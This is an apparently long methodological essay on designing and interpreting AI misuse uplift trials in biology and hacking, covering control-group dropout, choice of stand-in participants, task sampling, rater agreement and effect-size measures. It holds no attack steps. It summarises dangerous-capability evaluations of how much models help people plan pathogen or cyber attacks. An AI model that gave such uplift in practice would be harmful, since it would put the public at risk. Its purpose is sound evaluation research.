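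Most misuse studies would avoid part of this problem, because the researchers choose the tasks and participants can't hold any back. METR is considering fixed tasks as one remedy, along with higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. It is also considering assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, as most misuse trials already do. But METR warns that this design makes it a bigger problem when people refuse to take part at all.

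When people refuse to work without AI, the effect on the result depends on when they refuse. Those who decline before random assignment are missing from both groups, so the comparison stays fair but describes only people willing to work without AI. In a misuse study, the missing people may be the most skilled AI users. People who leave after learning they are in the control group bias the comparison itself. If those who struggle most leave and the researchers count only those who finish, the control group looks too able and the uplift too small. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure can make the uplift look too large, because some of them could have done the task if they had tried. Researchers should report both calculations. They could also encourage control participants to stay by offering them access to the AI after the study.

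If recruitment becomes too difficult, researchers may have to give the control group an old AI model instead of none, or reuse the results of earlier control groups. Using an old model is easier to defend because random assignment still keeps the groups comparable, but the study then measures only what newer models add. Reusing earlier results assumes that conditions have stayed the same, an assumption that failed in the NAEP reading test.

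Even control participants who are willing to work without AI may become less like those in earlier studies. If people lose the habit of working without AI, control groups will do worse, and measured uplift will rise even when new models are no better. This wouldn't affect the treatment group's success rate, so researchers should always publish that rate beside the uplift.

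## Choosing participants who stand in for attackers

Researchers can't recruit the people they are worried about, so they recruit students, office workers and hobbyists as stand-ins. Whom they choose affects the result, because the same AI system can help one person a great deal and slow another down. A laboratory trial might show no uplift among undergraduates but plenty among trained technicians, or the reverse.

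### Why the same help suits some people and hinders others

Educational psychologists call it an aptitude-treatment interaction when the effect of a teaching method depends on a characteristic of the learner, such as ability or prior knowledge. Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow collected the evidence in *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977). Closely guided teaching tended to suit weaker students, while stronger students often did as well or better when they had to organise the material themselves. The experiment on reading a mathematics test aloud, in which only the pupils with disabilities benefited, found the same kind of interaction. In a sample with equal numbers of pupils with and without disabilities, the average gain would be 0.38 standard deviations, which is half the gain of the pupils with disabilities and more than the others gained.

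Many reported interactions did not replicate, partly because the samples were small. Detecting a difference between two groups' gains takes about four times as many people as detecting a gain of the same size across everyone, because each group's gain comes from only half of the participants and the difference combines the errors in both gains.

The expertise-reversal effect is an interaction in which help that beginners need hinders people who know more. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues demonstrated it with trainee electricians who studied circuit diagrams. Beginners learned more from diagrams with written explanations, but more experienced trainees learned more from the diagrams alone. Kalyuga and colleagues think experienced learners waste attention matching the text to what they already know.

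An expert who consults a chatbot has a similar burden, since they must read the answer, check it and reconcile it with their own plan. This may help explain METR's first experiment, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well. But METR did not give the same tasks to beginners, so the experiment can't show that expertise caused the slowdown.

### RAND's trial with novices and technical participants

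The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's hacking trial to find out how AI changes the threat from people less skilled than expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and sorted participants into skill tiers. The AI models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. These challenges formed three attack chains, each a linked series of steps from the start of an attack to its end.

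On the easiest chain, the novices' gain was 18 percentage points and the technical participants' gain was 5. The 13-point difference looks like an aptitude-treatment interaction, but the trial was much too small to establish one. If the 157 participants had split evenly between two tiers and about half had completed the chain, the difference would have a margin of error of about 31 points. To detect a true difference of 13 points four times out of five, RAND would have needed around 1,850 people.

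Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' larger gains on the opening questions "onboarding" uplift, to distinguish them from "execution" uplift, which would help people throughout the attack. Onboarding uplift alone can increase the number of successful attackers. Suppose 40% of novices get past the opening steps without AI and 70% with it, and in both groups a quarter of those people finish. AI then raises the completion rate from 10% to 17.5%, even though it doesn't help with the later steps.

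The early gains may have come from the AI's help with basic skills or from its effect on motivation, and which explanation is right matters for assessing risk. If the AI helped with basic skills, a determined attacker who lacks them would benefit much as the novices did. But if it mainly kept discouraged volunteers from giving up, it would add less for an attacker who would persist anyway. A third group could help separate the two explanations if its participants had a human helper who offered encouragement but no technical advice.

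Newer agents may make the skill tiers less important. In the re-test by Sperisen and colleagues, an agent solved challenges that even participants with some cybersecurity background had failed to solve, and its user needed little more than the ability to install it. For attacks like these, researchers may learn more by sorting participants by their skill with software than by their knowledge of hacking.

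### Evidence that skilled people gain more

A large hacking competition in November 2025 points to bigger gains for skilled people, at least in speed. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, by the security training and competition company Hack The Box, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 teams that did not. The teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. The company filtered both kinds of team by their final ranking.

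| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed advantage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

AI's advantage in solving challenges shrank towards the top of the ranking, while its advantage in speed grew. The best human-only teams could already solve most of the challenges, so there was little room for AI to raise their solve rate. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it. They often got stuck in unproductive loops.

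These figures can't show what AI does for a person of a given skill. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more motivated or more able. The ranking also includes any help from AI, so an average team that AI lifted up the table would count as elite. And 5% of 120 teams is only six. A better study would measure everyone's skill beforehand and then assign AI access at random within each skill level.

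OpenAI's January 2024 trial came closer to that design, because it tested both biology experts and students. AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. But the experts had a research version of GPT-4 and the students had the standard one, so the model may explain some of the difference. Neither gain was statistically significant, and both versions are now very old.

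More recent trials have tested trained biologists without a matching group of novices. In the virology trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, PhD-level biologists with AI earned 64% of the available marks for a written protocol, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. *Section 2*, a summary of the safety evaluations in the model's system card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants with Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants with the still older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures. Chance differences between small groups probably explain why participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, though Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful.

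Experts also differ in how closely their field matches the task. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired each of five PhD-level biologists with a specialist in using AI and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an invented disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can make up for much of the gap between neighbouring fields, but the study had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how large the gap would have been.

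Specialists did better in the November exercise for Mythos 5.2. A team of experts on the scenario's subject submitted the highest-rated plan, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time saved had not led the experts to a workable plan.

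None of these biology studies involved laboratory work. They make it plausible that trained people gain more from AI than less trained people do, but only OpenAI's trial tested both groups, and it gave each group a different version of the model.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Critics of novice trials argue that these trials test the wrong people. Someone with training knows what to ask an AI system, can recognise a bad answer and already has some of the practical skill. A model is therefore likely to bring trained people to a dangerous level of ability before it brings beginners there. By the time a novice trial detects uplift, trained people could have had it for several generations of models. Many past attackers also had training. Members with graduate degrees in science worked on the weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI attributed the 2001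 letter attacks in the United States to a senior scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a large scale if they could. A country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs would then have about 300 would-be attackers without a biology PhD and 0.2 with one. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. If AI gave each expert a 15% chance of success, novices would pose the same total danger with a 0.01% chance each.

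That reply is a better reason to worry about novices than to test them. With a success rate of one in 10,000, any affordable trial would record no successes in either group. The calculation also assumes that the wish to cause harm is unrelated to training, but a determined person can study for years, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo can recruit people who already have the skills.

Amazon's trial of CBRN planning excluded people with more than a low level of expertise. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The better one is that most developers' safety frameworks concern whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. The other is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect, but random assignment should prevent this by putting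 similar numbers of experts in both groups.

Some frameworks also cover skilled attackers. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, while its higher one concerns a well-resourced team that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Undergraduates are reasonable participants for a study of the lower threshold, but their results would provide almost no evidence about the higher one.

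A developer that wants early warning should start with people who have partial training, such as laboratory technicians or biologists from a neighbouring field. There are more of them than leading specialists, and they have gaps in their training that an AI system might fill. Their ability also varies a lot, so a few unusually able people could distort a comparison between small groups. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching participants on experience before random assignment, as Yu and colleagues did with penetration testers, or by having each person do similar tasks with and without AI.

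### How volunteers differ from attackers

Even participants with the right skills differ from attackers in motive, persistence and how they came to be involved. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, mainly through academic contacts, mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 were included in the study. Each received about a page on an invented attacker, including a life history and motives, and wrote the plan in the first person. Such a profile can make plans more realistic and easier to compare, but it can't make a student care whether the plan would work.

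Low motivation affects both groups, but its effects cancel out only if AI is equally useful to keen and bored participants. AI that does the tedious parts may help bored people most, in which case volunteers' results exaggerate the uplift for an attacker. If people have to question the AI repeatedly to get good answers, bored participants will miss much of the benefit and the results will understate the uplift. Researchers could test this by offering a randomly chosen half of each group a large bonus for success, provided they can stop control participants from cheating to earn it.

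Attackers can also keep trying. Amazon's participants wrote their first plans in a six-hour session, and graders were told that a real adversary might have weeks or months. If each attempt at a task succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 10% with it, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 64% without AI and 88% with it. The gap widens from 5 percentage points to 24, although AI no longer doubles the chance of success. But if people fail because they lack a particular piece of knowledge, repeated attempts won't help them, and AI that supplies it could make a much larger difference. Researchers can distinguish these cases by allowing several attempts and recording each one.

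Self-selection is the hardest difference between participants and attackers to correct. Volunteers come forward because they are curious or want the money, while people who attempt a serious attack have already chosen a target, put up with setbacks and accepted the risk of prison. Degrees and job titles don't measure any of this. Anthropic's analysis of how people misuse its models suggests that technical skill may not be the best way to classify attackers either. Anthropic concluded that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors now depends on "orchestration", which roughly means how well someone directs AI through a larger operation. Researchers could recruit people with this skill from any field, such as those who use AI agents every day at work.

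### When the best performers matter more than the average

Education researchers usually report average gains because schools want methods that work for most pupils. In a misuse study, the average participant may matter very little if only the best few could do any damage. Two AI systems can produce the same average uplift but very different numbers of people capable of doing damage.

Suppose people's scores on a task follow a normal curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and only someone who scores above 80 could carry out an attack. The table compares three AI systems that each raise the average by 5 points. The first helps everyone equally. The second gives larger gains to people who would score higher unaided, adding nothing for someone at 30, 5 points for someone at 50 and 10 points for someone at 70. The third does the reverse, adding 10 points at 30 and nothing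 at 70.

| Condition | Average score | Standard deviation | People above 80, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 10 | 1.3 |
| AI that helps everyone equally | 55 | 10 | 6.2 |
| AI that helps the strongest most | 55 | 12.5 | 22.8 |
| AI that helps the weakest most | 55 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

The AI that helps the strongest most puts nearly four times as many people above 80 as the AI that helps everyone equally. In a trial where everyone has to use the AI, the one that helps the weakest most seems to reduce the danger, because it slightly hinders the very best, as in the expertise-reversal effect. Outside such a trial that reduction would disappear, because a capable attacker who found the AI a nuisance would switch it off.

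A trial with about 63 people in each group would detect the 5-point average gain four times out of five. Telling the first two AI systems apart by the share of people who score above 80 would take roughly 800 people per system. With 75 people per group, about as many as in Active Site's trial, between one and two people using the more dangerous system would score above 80 on average, and in nearly a fifth of such trials none would.

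Comparing the spread of scores takes fewer people. About 160 per group would usually be enough to show that the standard deviation had risen from 10 to 12.5. But using that spread to estimate how many people would score above 80 depends on the assumed distribution being accurate at its far end, where there are almost no data to check it. Group size also affects the best result, because a larger group has more chances to include an exceptional performer. In the Hack The Box competition, the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best team with AI solved 32, but there were eight times as many human-only teams.

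Researchers can do better by recruiting strong performers from the start. In the example, about 7% of people would score above 65 without AI. If a trial recruited only them, 9% would score above 80 with the AI that helps everyone equally and 34% with the AI that helps the strongest most. About 40 people with each system would be enough to tell the two systems apart, instead of 800. The researchers would have to screen about 1,200 people to find those 80, but a short written or computer test costs far less than weeks in a laboratory.

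No screening test is perfect, and some people would pass by luck, so the trial would need to be somewhat larger. Screening only for unaided ability could also miss the people who matter most. Riedl and Weidmann found a fairly weak link between how well people did alone and how well they did with AI, so the screening should include a short, harmless task with an AI system and another without one.

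## Tasks, scoring and raters

Someone who does well on a short screening task may be unusually able, or may have been given a task that suited them. The same uncertainty applies to a whole trial, because an AI system that helps a lot with three tasks might help very little with the next three. Researchers sample tasks as well as people, and they usually have far fewer tasks than people.

### Where differences in scores come from

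Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a way to work out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Suppose a group of people all do several tasks, and several raters mark every attempt. Some people will score higher overall, some tasks will be harder and some raters will be stricter. Scores also vary because of interactions, which are effects of particular combinations of people, tasks and raters. In a person-by-task interaction, for example, one pupil is better at electricity and another at biology, so a single task can't show who is better at science.

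When raters agree closely, the reliability of a ranking of people depends on how large that interaction is and how many tasks they do:

reliability = person variance / (person variance + interaction variance / number of tasks)

If a fifth of the variation in scores comes from people's overall ability and the rest from the interaction between person and task, one task gives a reliability of 0.2. Using sixteen tasks raises it to 0.8, a common target for decisions about individuals.

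*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the theory to practical tests in schools and the US military. Pupils did investigations such as finding out which paper towel soaks up the most water. Marine riflemen did 35 tasks, including installing a field telephone and performing CPR, while former non-commissioned officers marked each step right or wrong.

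| Test | Share of variation from the person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| School science investigations | 82% | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| California's state science assessment | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinists' work | 60% | 17 |
| Marine riflemen's work | 55% | 35 |

Differences between raters contributed almost nothing, so one well-trained rater might have been enough. Nearly all the error came from the choice of tasks.

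Doctors' success in diagnosing one case is also a poor guide to their success on the next, as Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka found in the 1970s. This "case specificity" is one reason medical schools now test students on a circuit of many short cases instead of one or two long ones.

Part of what looks like a task effect is inconsistency from day to day. When 26 of the pupils repeated two of the science tasks five months later, many who had done better on the first task now did better on the second, and vice versa. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* revised the earlier interpretation and concluded that both the task and the occasion mattered. A novice who fails a laboratory task on Monday might pass it on Thursday, which is a good reason to allow several attempts.

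These findings are about ranking individuals, so they apply directly to screening tests. An uplift trial compares group averages, in which one person's luck with a task tends to offset another's. But if a task happens to suit the AI, the whole treatment group benefits, and adding participants doesn't average out this treatment-by-task interaction.

### Why more participants cannot make up for too few tasks

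Two sources of error affect a trial's estimate of average uplift. The people in the two groups may differ by chance, and the tasks may suit the AI better or worse than other tasks would have.

error variance = 2 × person variance / people per group + variance of uplift between tasks / number of tasks

The first part has a 2 because both groups contribute chance differences. Suppose a trial has 75 people per group and three tasks, and the uplift varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3. Uplift is measured in standard deviations of people's scores, so the person variance is 1. The first part is 2/75, or 0.027, and the second is 0.3²/3, or 0.030. Their sum is 0.057, and its square root is the standard error, 0.24.

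| People per group | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 750 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 0.17 |
| 75 | 12 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 12 | 0.12 |

Recruiting ten times as many people improves the estimate about as much as using four times as many tasks. With three tasks, a standard error of 0.17 remains however many people take part. An analyst who ignored the variation between tasks would report a standard error of 0.16 for the original trial and would call an uplift of 0.4 statistically significant, when it could easily be due to which three tasks the team happened to choose.

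The second part of the formula comes from *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* (Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 75 sets of results from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health. It treated each test question as one of many that the researchers could have asked. In the most extreme case, this made the standard error more than four times as large, which is like losing fifteen of every sixteen participants. *Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials* (Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues) examined 15 education trials in poorer countries. Among the trials with significant effects, 41% had results compatible with no effect once the uncertainty from the choice of questions was included. In one trial, a single question accounted for nearly 40% of the gain.

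The problem also arises in medicine. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) pooled 24 antidepressant trials that had scored patients on 17 symptoms. The drugs helped on average, but their effect varied between symptoms by almost as much as the average effect.

A spread of 0.3 may well be too low for an uplift study. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) found average spreads of 0.2 on tests that education researchers had written themselves and 0.1 on independent tests. With a spread of 0.2, the trial in the example would have a standard error of 0.20, which would fall only to 0.12 with unlimited participants. But the questions on a school test resemble each other much more than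 growing cells resembles assembling DNA. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's effect in the study by Zhang and colleagues ranged from a slight loss on the virology design exercise to a gain of 0.61 on a programming exercise.

Researchers can check how fragile a published result is without the raw data. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of an effect of 0.3 with a reported standard error of 0.1, which looks secure. On a 20-question test, this result would lose statistical significance if the effect's standard deviation across questions reached 0.52. By the same formula, a three-task study's result would lose significance at a standard deviation of only 0.20.

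Ordinary reliability figures don't reflect this. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), a survey of 889 datasets, uses six methods of estimating reliability, all of which treat the questions as fixed. A figure of 0.9 therefore describes how precisely those questions rank people, not whether other questions would show the same uplift.

The extra error matters only if researchers want to generalise beyond the tasks they tested. If three tasks are the only route to some outcome, the team can treat them as fixed and leave the extra error out. Hong and colleagues could defend that choice for their three core tasks, as long as they claimed nothing about laboratory work in general. A company that wants to say its model gives novices little help with biology needs to include the extra error.

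The best remedy is to use more tasks. A team could write twelve short tasks and give each participant three, as national school surveys do when they spread a large pool of questions across pupils. The standard error would fall to roughly 0.18 without taking any more of the participants' time. But the team would have to develop and test four times as many tasks, and no participant would attempt a whole sequence.

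Even a perfectly measured average uplift is a poor forecast for any one task. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation across tasks is 0.3, the uplift on a new task would usually lie between −0.1 and 1.1. Researchers should therefore publish the uplift for each task alongside the average.

### Credit for partial progress

A trial can count only people who finish, count those who reach a chosen milestone, or record every step that each person completes.

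| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing success | It is closest to the outcome that matters | So few people succeed that the trial misses a real effect |
| Milestone | More people reach it, so a smaller trial can detect a difference | People who reach it may never finish |
| Step-by-step progress | It uses everyone's results and shows where AI helps | Easy early steps can count as much as the hardest one |

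Active Site's trial shows how all-or-nothing scoring can leave a study with too little statistical power when few participants finish the task. Hong and colleagues chose about 75 people per group because they expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core series, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer than 7% of either group completed it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

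Scoring milestones can recover some of that information. Suppose AI roughly doubles the odds of success at every stage. If 5% of the control group and 10% of the treatment group finish the task, a trial needs about 430 people per group to detect the difference. If 40% and 58% reach an earlier milestone, it needs about 120 per group.

Hong and colleagues preregistered a milestone for each task. For cell culture, the milestone was one successful round of growing the cells, while full success required three in a row. The AI group did better on the milestones in every task except virus production. But most milestones came late in the work, so someone who had nearly reached one got the same score as someone who had barely begun. The step-by-step analysis captured this difference in progress, and its results favoured the AI group almost throughout.

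Researchers should report passes at each step as a share of everyone who started, because the people who reach a late step are no longer a random sample. Suppose 60 of 100 people with AI reach the last step and 15 pass it, while 30 of 100 people without AI reach it and 15 pass. Among those who reach the step, the pass rate is 25% with AI and 50% without, which makes the AI look harmful there. A likelier explanation is that AI helped another 30 weaker people reach a step they could not pass, while the strongest 15 in each group passed. As a share of everyone who started, the pass rate is 15% in both groups, so the AI did not change the number of people who finished.

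Researchers who add the steps into a single score must decide how much each should count. If choosing materials and producing a working product each earn one point, an AI that only helps people get started can show a large uplift without enabling anyone to succeed. Specialists could set the weights beforehand by estimating how many novices would fail at each step. A list of steps also assumes one way of working. Anyone who reaches the goal by another route should get full marks, particularly since an AI system may suggest a route the researchers hadn't considered.

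The team should use a pilot with real novices to choose between the three methods. If perhaps a fifth of them can finish without AI, full success is a sensible main outcome. If almost none can, the team should choose a milestone before the trial starts and ask specialists how likely someone who reaches it is to finish.

### Training raters and checking their agreement

Shavelson and colleagues' finding that the choice of rater hardly affects scores won't hold for every uplift study. Their raters checked visible steps or used a well-practised scoring guide. An expert reading a weapon plan has to judge whether it would work when nobody can test it. The chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely even about how knowledgeable the model seemed.

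Exam boards reduce such differences by training raters on sample answers with agreed marks. Raters discuss where they differed and begin real marking only once they are close to the agreed standard. The board then mixes more pre-marked answers into each rater's pile to detect anyone becoming stricter or more lenient. An uplift team could do the same with plans from its pilot. It should also give each rater a similar number of plans from both groups, in random order, so that a harsh rater doesn't lower one group's average more than the other's.

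The percentage of plans on which two raters agree can be misleading when most plans fail. If both raters fail 90% of plans at random, they will agree 82% of the time (81% both fail, 1% both pass). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agree on 88% of plans, but because most plans fail, they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore only (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.33. A report that gives only the percentage doesn't show how little the raters agree beyond chance.

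When raters disagree by more than a set amount, many studies call in another expert, as Gupta and colleagues did for Amazon's plans. The extra expert should not see the earlier scores. This procedure can't catch an error that both raters make, so the team should also send a random sample of the undisputed plans to another expert.

Inconsistent marking makes uplift look smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations, because random errors spread the scores out. *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* (Gilbert, 2025) explains that the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.49, a true uplift of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as 0.35. Researchers can recover the true effect by dividing the measured effect by the same square root. Inconsistent marking doesn't bias uplift measured in raw marks, but makes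 the estimate less precise.

### How AI-written text can influence a blind rater

Even when raters aren't told which group produced a plan, its style can reveal who had the AI. Chatbot text is often longer, more fluent and full of headings and lists, which can also lead raters to give it marks it doesn't deserve.

Length is an old problem in essay marking. In 2005 Les Perelman, who directed a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at a few dozen marked sample essays for the SAT. He reported that length alone could predict more than 90% of the marks. The markers may have rewarded padding, or good writers may have had more to say in the time allowed. But when a chatbot writes the text, length no longer shows how much the person had to say.

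A marking guide can make the problem worse by giving credit for completeness. Suppose a harmless planning task calls for six precautions. A control participant lists five. A treatment participant pastes in a list of twenty, which includes all six and fourteen that don't apply. A rater who ticks off the required items will give the longer list the higher mark, although the participant who pasted it may not know which precautions matter. Researchers can set a word limit, ask participants to name and justify only their most important choices, or deduct marks for irrelevant and mistaken items.

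Raters who recognise AI text may mark it up because they assume the chatbot got the details right, or mark it down because its style irritates them. The simplest check is to have raters score each plan and then guess which group it came from. In a study with two equal groups, the blinding has worked if they are right about half the time and has largely failed if they are right 80% of the time, though even then their scores may be fair.

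A small experiment can measure the effect of style. The team takes plans from the control group, has an editor or an AI rewrite them in a chatbot's style without changing the content, and sends the original and rewritten versions to different raters. A specialist would have to check that the rewriting had not corrected any mistakes. If the rewritten versions score 0.6 points higher and the trial's measured uplift is 1 point, style could explain more than half of the uplift. Adding raters would not remove the effect of style, because a preference that they all share remains in the average.

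In the school science study, marks based on pupils' notebooks agreed well with marks from direct observation, with correlations of 0.84 on one task and 0.71 on another. Notebooks are also much cheaper to mark than live work. But uplift researchers can't rely on this result if participants may use AI to write up their notes, because the AI could produce a tidy record of work that went badly. Where possible, they would do better to avoid judging prose and instead test the product itself or watch people work.

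### Tasks that suit the treatment too well

A teaching programme on fractions will look more effective on a fractions test than on a general mathematics test. Education researchers call a test over-aligned when it matches the treatment so closely that the gains don't carry over to other tests. *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes, and found that effects were about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent ones.

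Gilbert and Soland found a similar gap across 54 outcomes from 32 trials. The average effect was about 0.10 standard deviations on independent tests and 0.14 higher on the researchers' own. About 15% of the difference disappeared once they allowed for how much the effect varied between questions. They suspect that researchers tend to pick questions that are sensitive to their programme but can't predict exactly which ones will be. In one reading programme with an average effect of about 0.5, the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3, though the programme reportedly hadn't taught it directly.

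Most of the gap remains unexplained. Few of the trials used both kinds of test, so other differences between studies may account for some of it. The independent test is also not always better. A general mathematics test, for example, can miss a real improvement in fractions because few of its questions involve them.

An uplift task can be unintentionally over-aligned with AI, for instance when researchers adapt it from a benchmark whose questions already spell out the problem. Conversely, if a task is difficult mostly because it requires manual skill, a trial may show no uplift from a model that would have been very useful for planning the same project.

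To guard against both errors, specialists who have not seen the model's results could write a pool of tasks based on an analysis of the real work, and the research team could draw some of them at random. This would give a fair estimate of average uplift. If the team also wants to know whether the model helps with anything dangerous, it should add the tasks where it expects AI to help most, since an attacker would look for those too. It should report the two sets separately, because the second would overstate average uplift.

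## Expressing the size of uplift

The same result can look large or small depending on how researchers express it. If AI raises novices' success rate on a task from 1% to 3%, the rate has tripled, but it has risen by only two percentage points, and 97 of 100 novices still fail. A reader who sees just one of these figures could easily misjudge the risk.

### Four measures of one result

In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The table uses 5% and 17% to calculate four common measures.

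| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 17 − 5 | 12 points |
| Risk ratio | 17 / 5 | 3.4 |
| Odds ratio | (17 / 83) / (5 / 95) | 3.9 |
| Standardised difference | 1.64 − 0.95 | 0.7 standard deviations |

The risk ratio, a term from medicine, is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 17% means odds of 17 to 83. The standardised difference is normally the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. When answers are only right or wrong, researchers can estimate it by assuming that performance follows a normal curve and that an answer is right when performance passes a certain level. If accuracy is 5% without AI and 17% with it, that level is about 1.64 standard deviations above average performance without AI and 0.95 above average performance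 with it, so AI has raised average performance by about 0.7 standard deviations.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, but most readers will take it for a risk ratio, and the risk ratio was about 3.5. (The table gives slightly lower figures because the published rates are rounded.) Elsewhere they describe the rise from 0.104 to 0.413 on the pathogen questions as "nearly four times", which is a risk ratio. The odds ratio for those questions is about 6. A reader who compared the two phrases would think that AI helped slightly less with the pathogen questions than overall, when it helped more.

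The distinction matters when a decision depends on a threshold. If a company had planned to strengthen its safeguards once novices became four times as accurate, this result would be above the threshold according to the phrase in the abstract but below it according to the accuracy rates. In this case, the statistical uncertainty is a bigger problem than the choice of measure. The odds ratio has a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87, which for a control group at 5% means a risk ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3. But the gap between the odds ratio and the risk ratio widens quickly as the control group does better.

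| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI, if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

Multiplying an odds ratio by the control group's odds gives the odds of success with AI, and dividing those odds by one plus themselves gives the success rate. If the odds ratio is 4.16 and 5% of the control group succeeds, the odds with AI are 4.16 × 5/95, or 0.219, and the success rate is 0.219 / 1.219, or 18%.

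Odds ratios are useful to statisticians because the standard model for right-or-wrong answers produces them and because they never imply a success rate above 100%. On a task that half of people can do unaided, a risk ratio of 4 would imply a success rate of 200%. Researchers can keep odds ratios in the analysis and convert them to success rates for the summary.

### How the pass mark changes the apparent uplift

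The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made American states report the percentage of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. In *The problem with "proficiency"*, Ho (2008) argued that a change in this percentage depends on both how much pupils improve and where the state sets the cut score, the minimum score that counts as proficient. Scores bunch around the average, so when everyone improves a little, many pupils cross a cut score in the middle and few cross one at either end.

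Suppose AI improves everyone's performance by half a standard deviation. The apparent uplift depends on how hard the test is to pass.

| Pass mark, relative to the unaided average | Pass without AI | Pass with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4 points | 2.9 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 31% | 15 points | 1.9 |
| At the average | 50% | 69% | 19 points | 1.4 |
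| 2 standard deviations below | 97.7% | 99.4% | 2 points | 1.02 |

The choice of measure also affects how two question sets in Zhang and colleagues' study compare. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points on the pathogen questions and by 23 on the virology test, so AI seems to have helped more with the pathogen questions. But accuracy rose by a factor of 4.0 on the first set and 5.4 on the second, which suggests the opposite. The standardised difference is about 1.04 for both, so AI may have helped equally with the two sets, and the virology questions may simply have been harder.

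Comparisons between novices and experts have this problem too. Suppose novices average two standard deviations below the pass mark and experts average exactly the pass mark. If both groups improve by half a standard deviation, the novices' success rate rises by 4 percentage points and the experts' by 19. But the novices' rate nearly triples, while the experts' grows by a factor of only 1.4. Evaluators could therefore conclude from the same data that AI mainly helps experts, if they compare percentage points, or that it mainly helps novices, if they compare ratios.

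A multiple in a system card therefore means little without the control group's success rate and the pass mark. A developer could get a smaller multiple from the same model by choosing an easier standard. This can also happen by accident when a team measures success at a milestone because too few people finish the task. In the table, the ratio is 1.4 for a milestone that half of people reach unaided and 2.9 for finishing the task, which only 2.3% do unaided.

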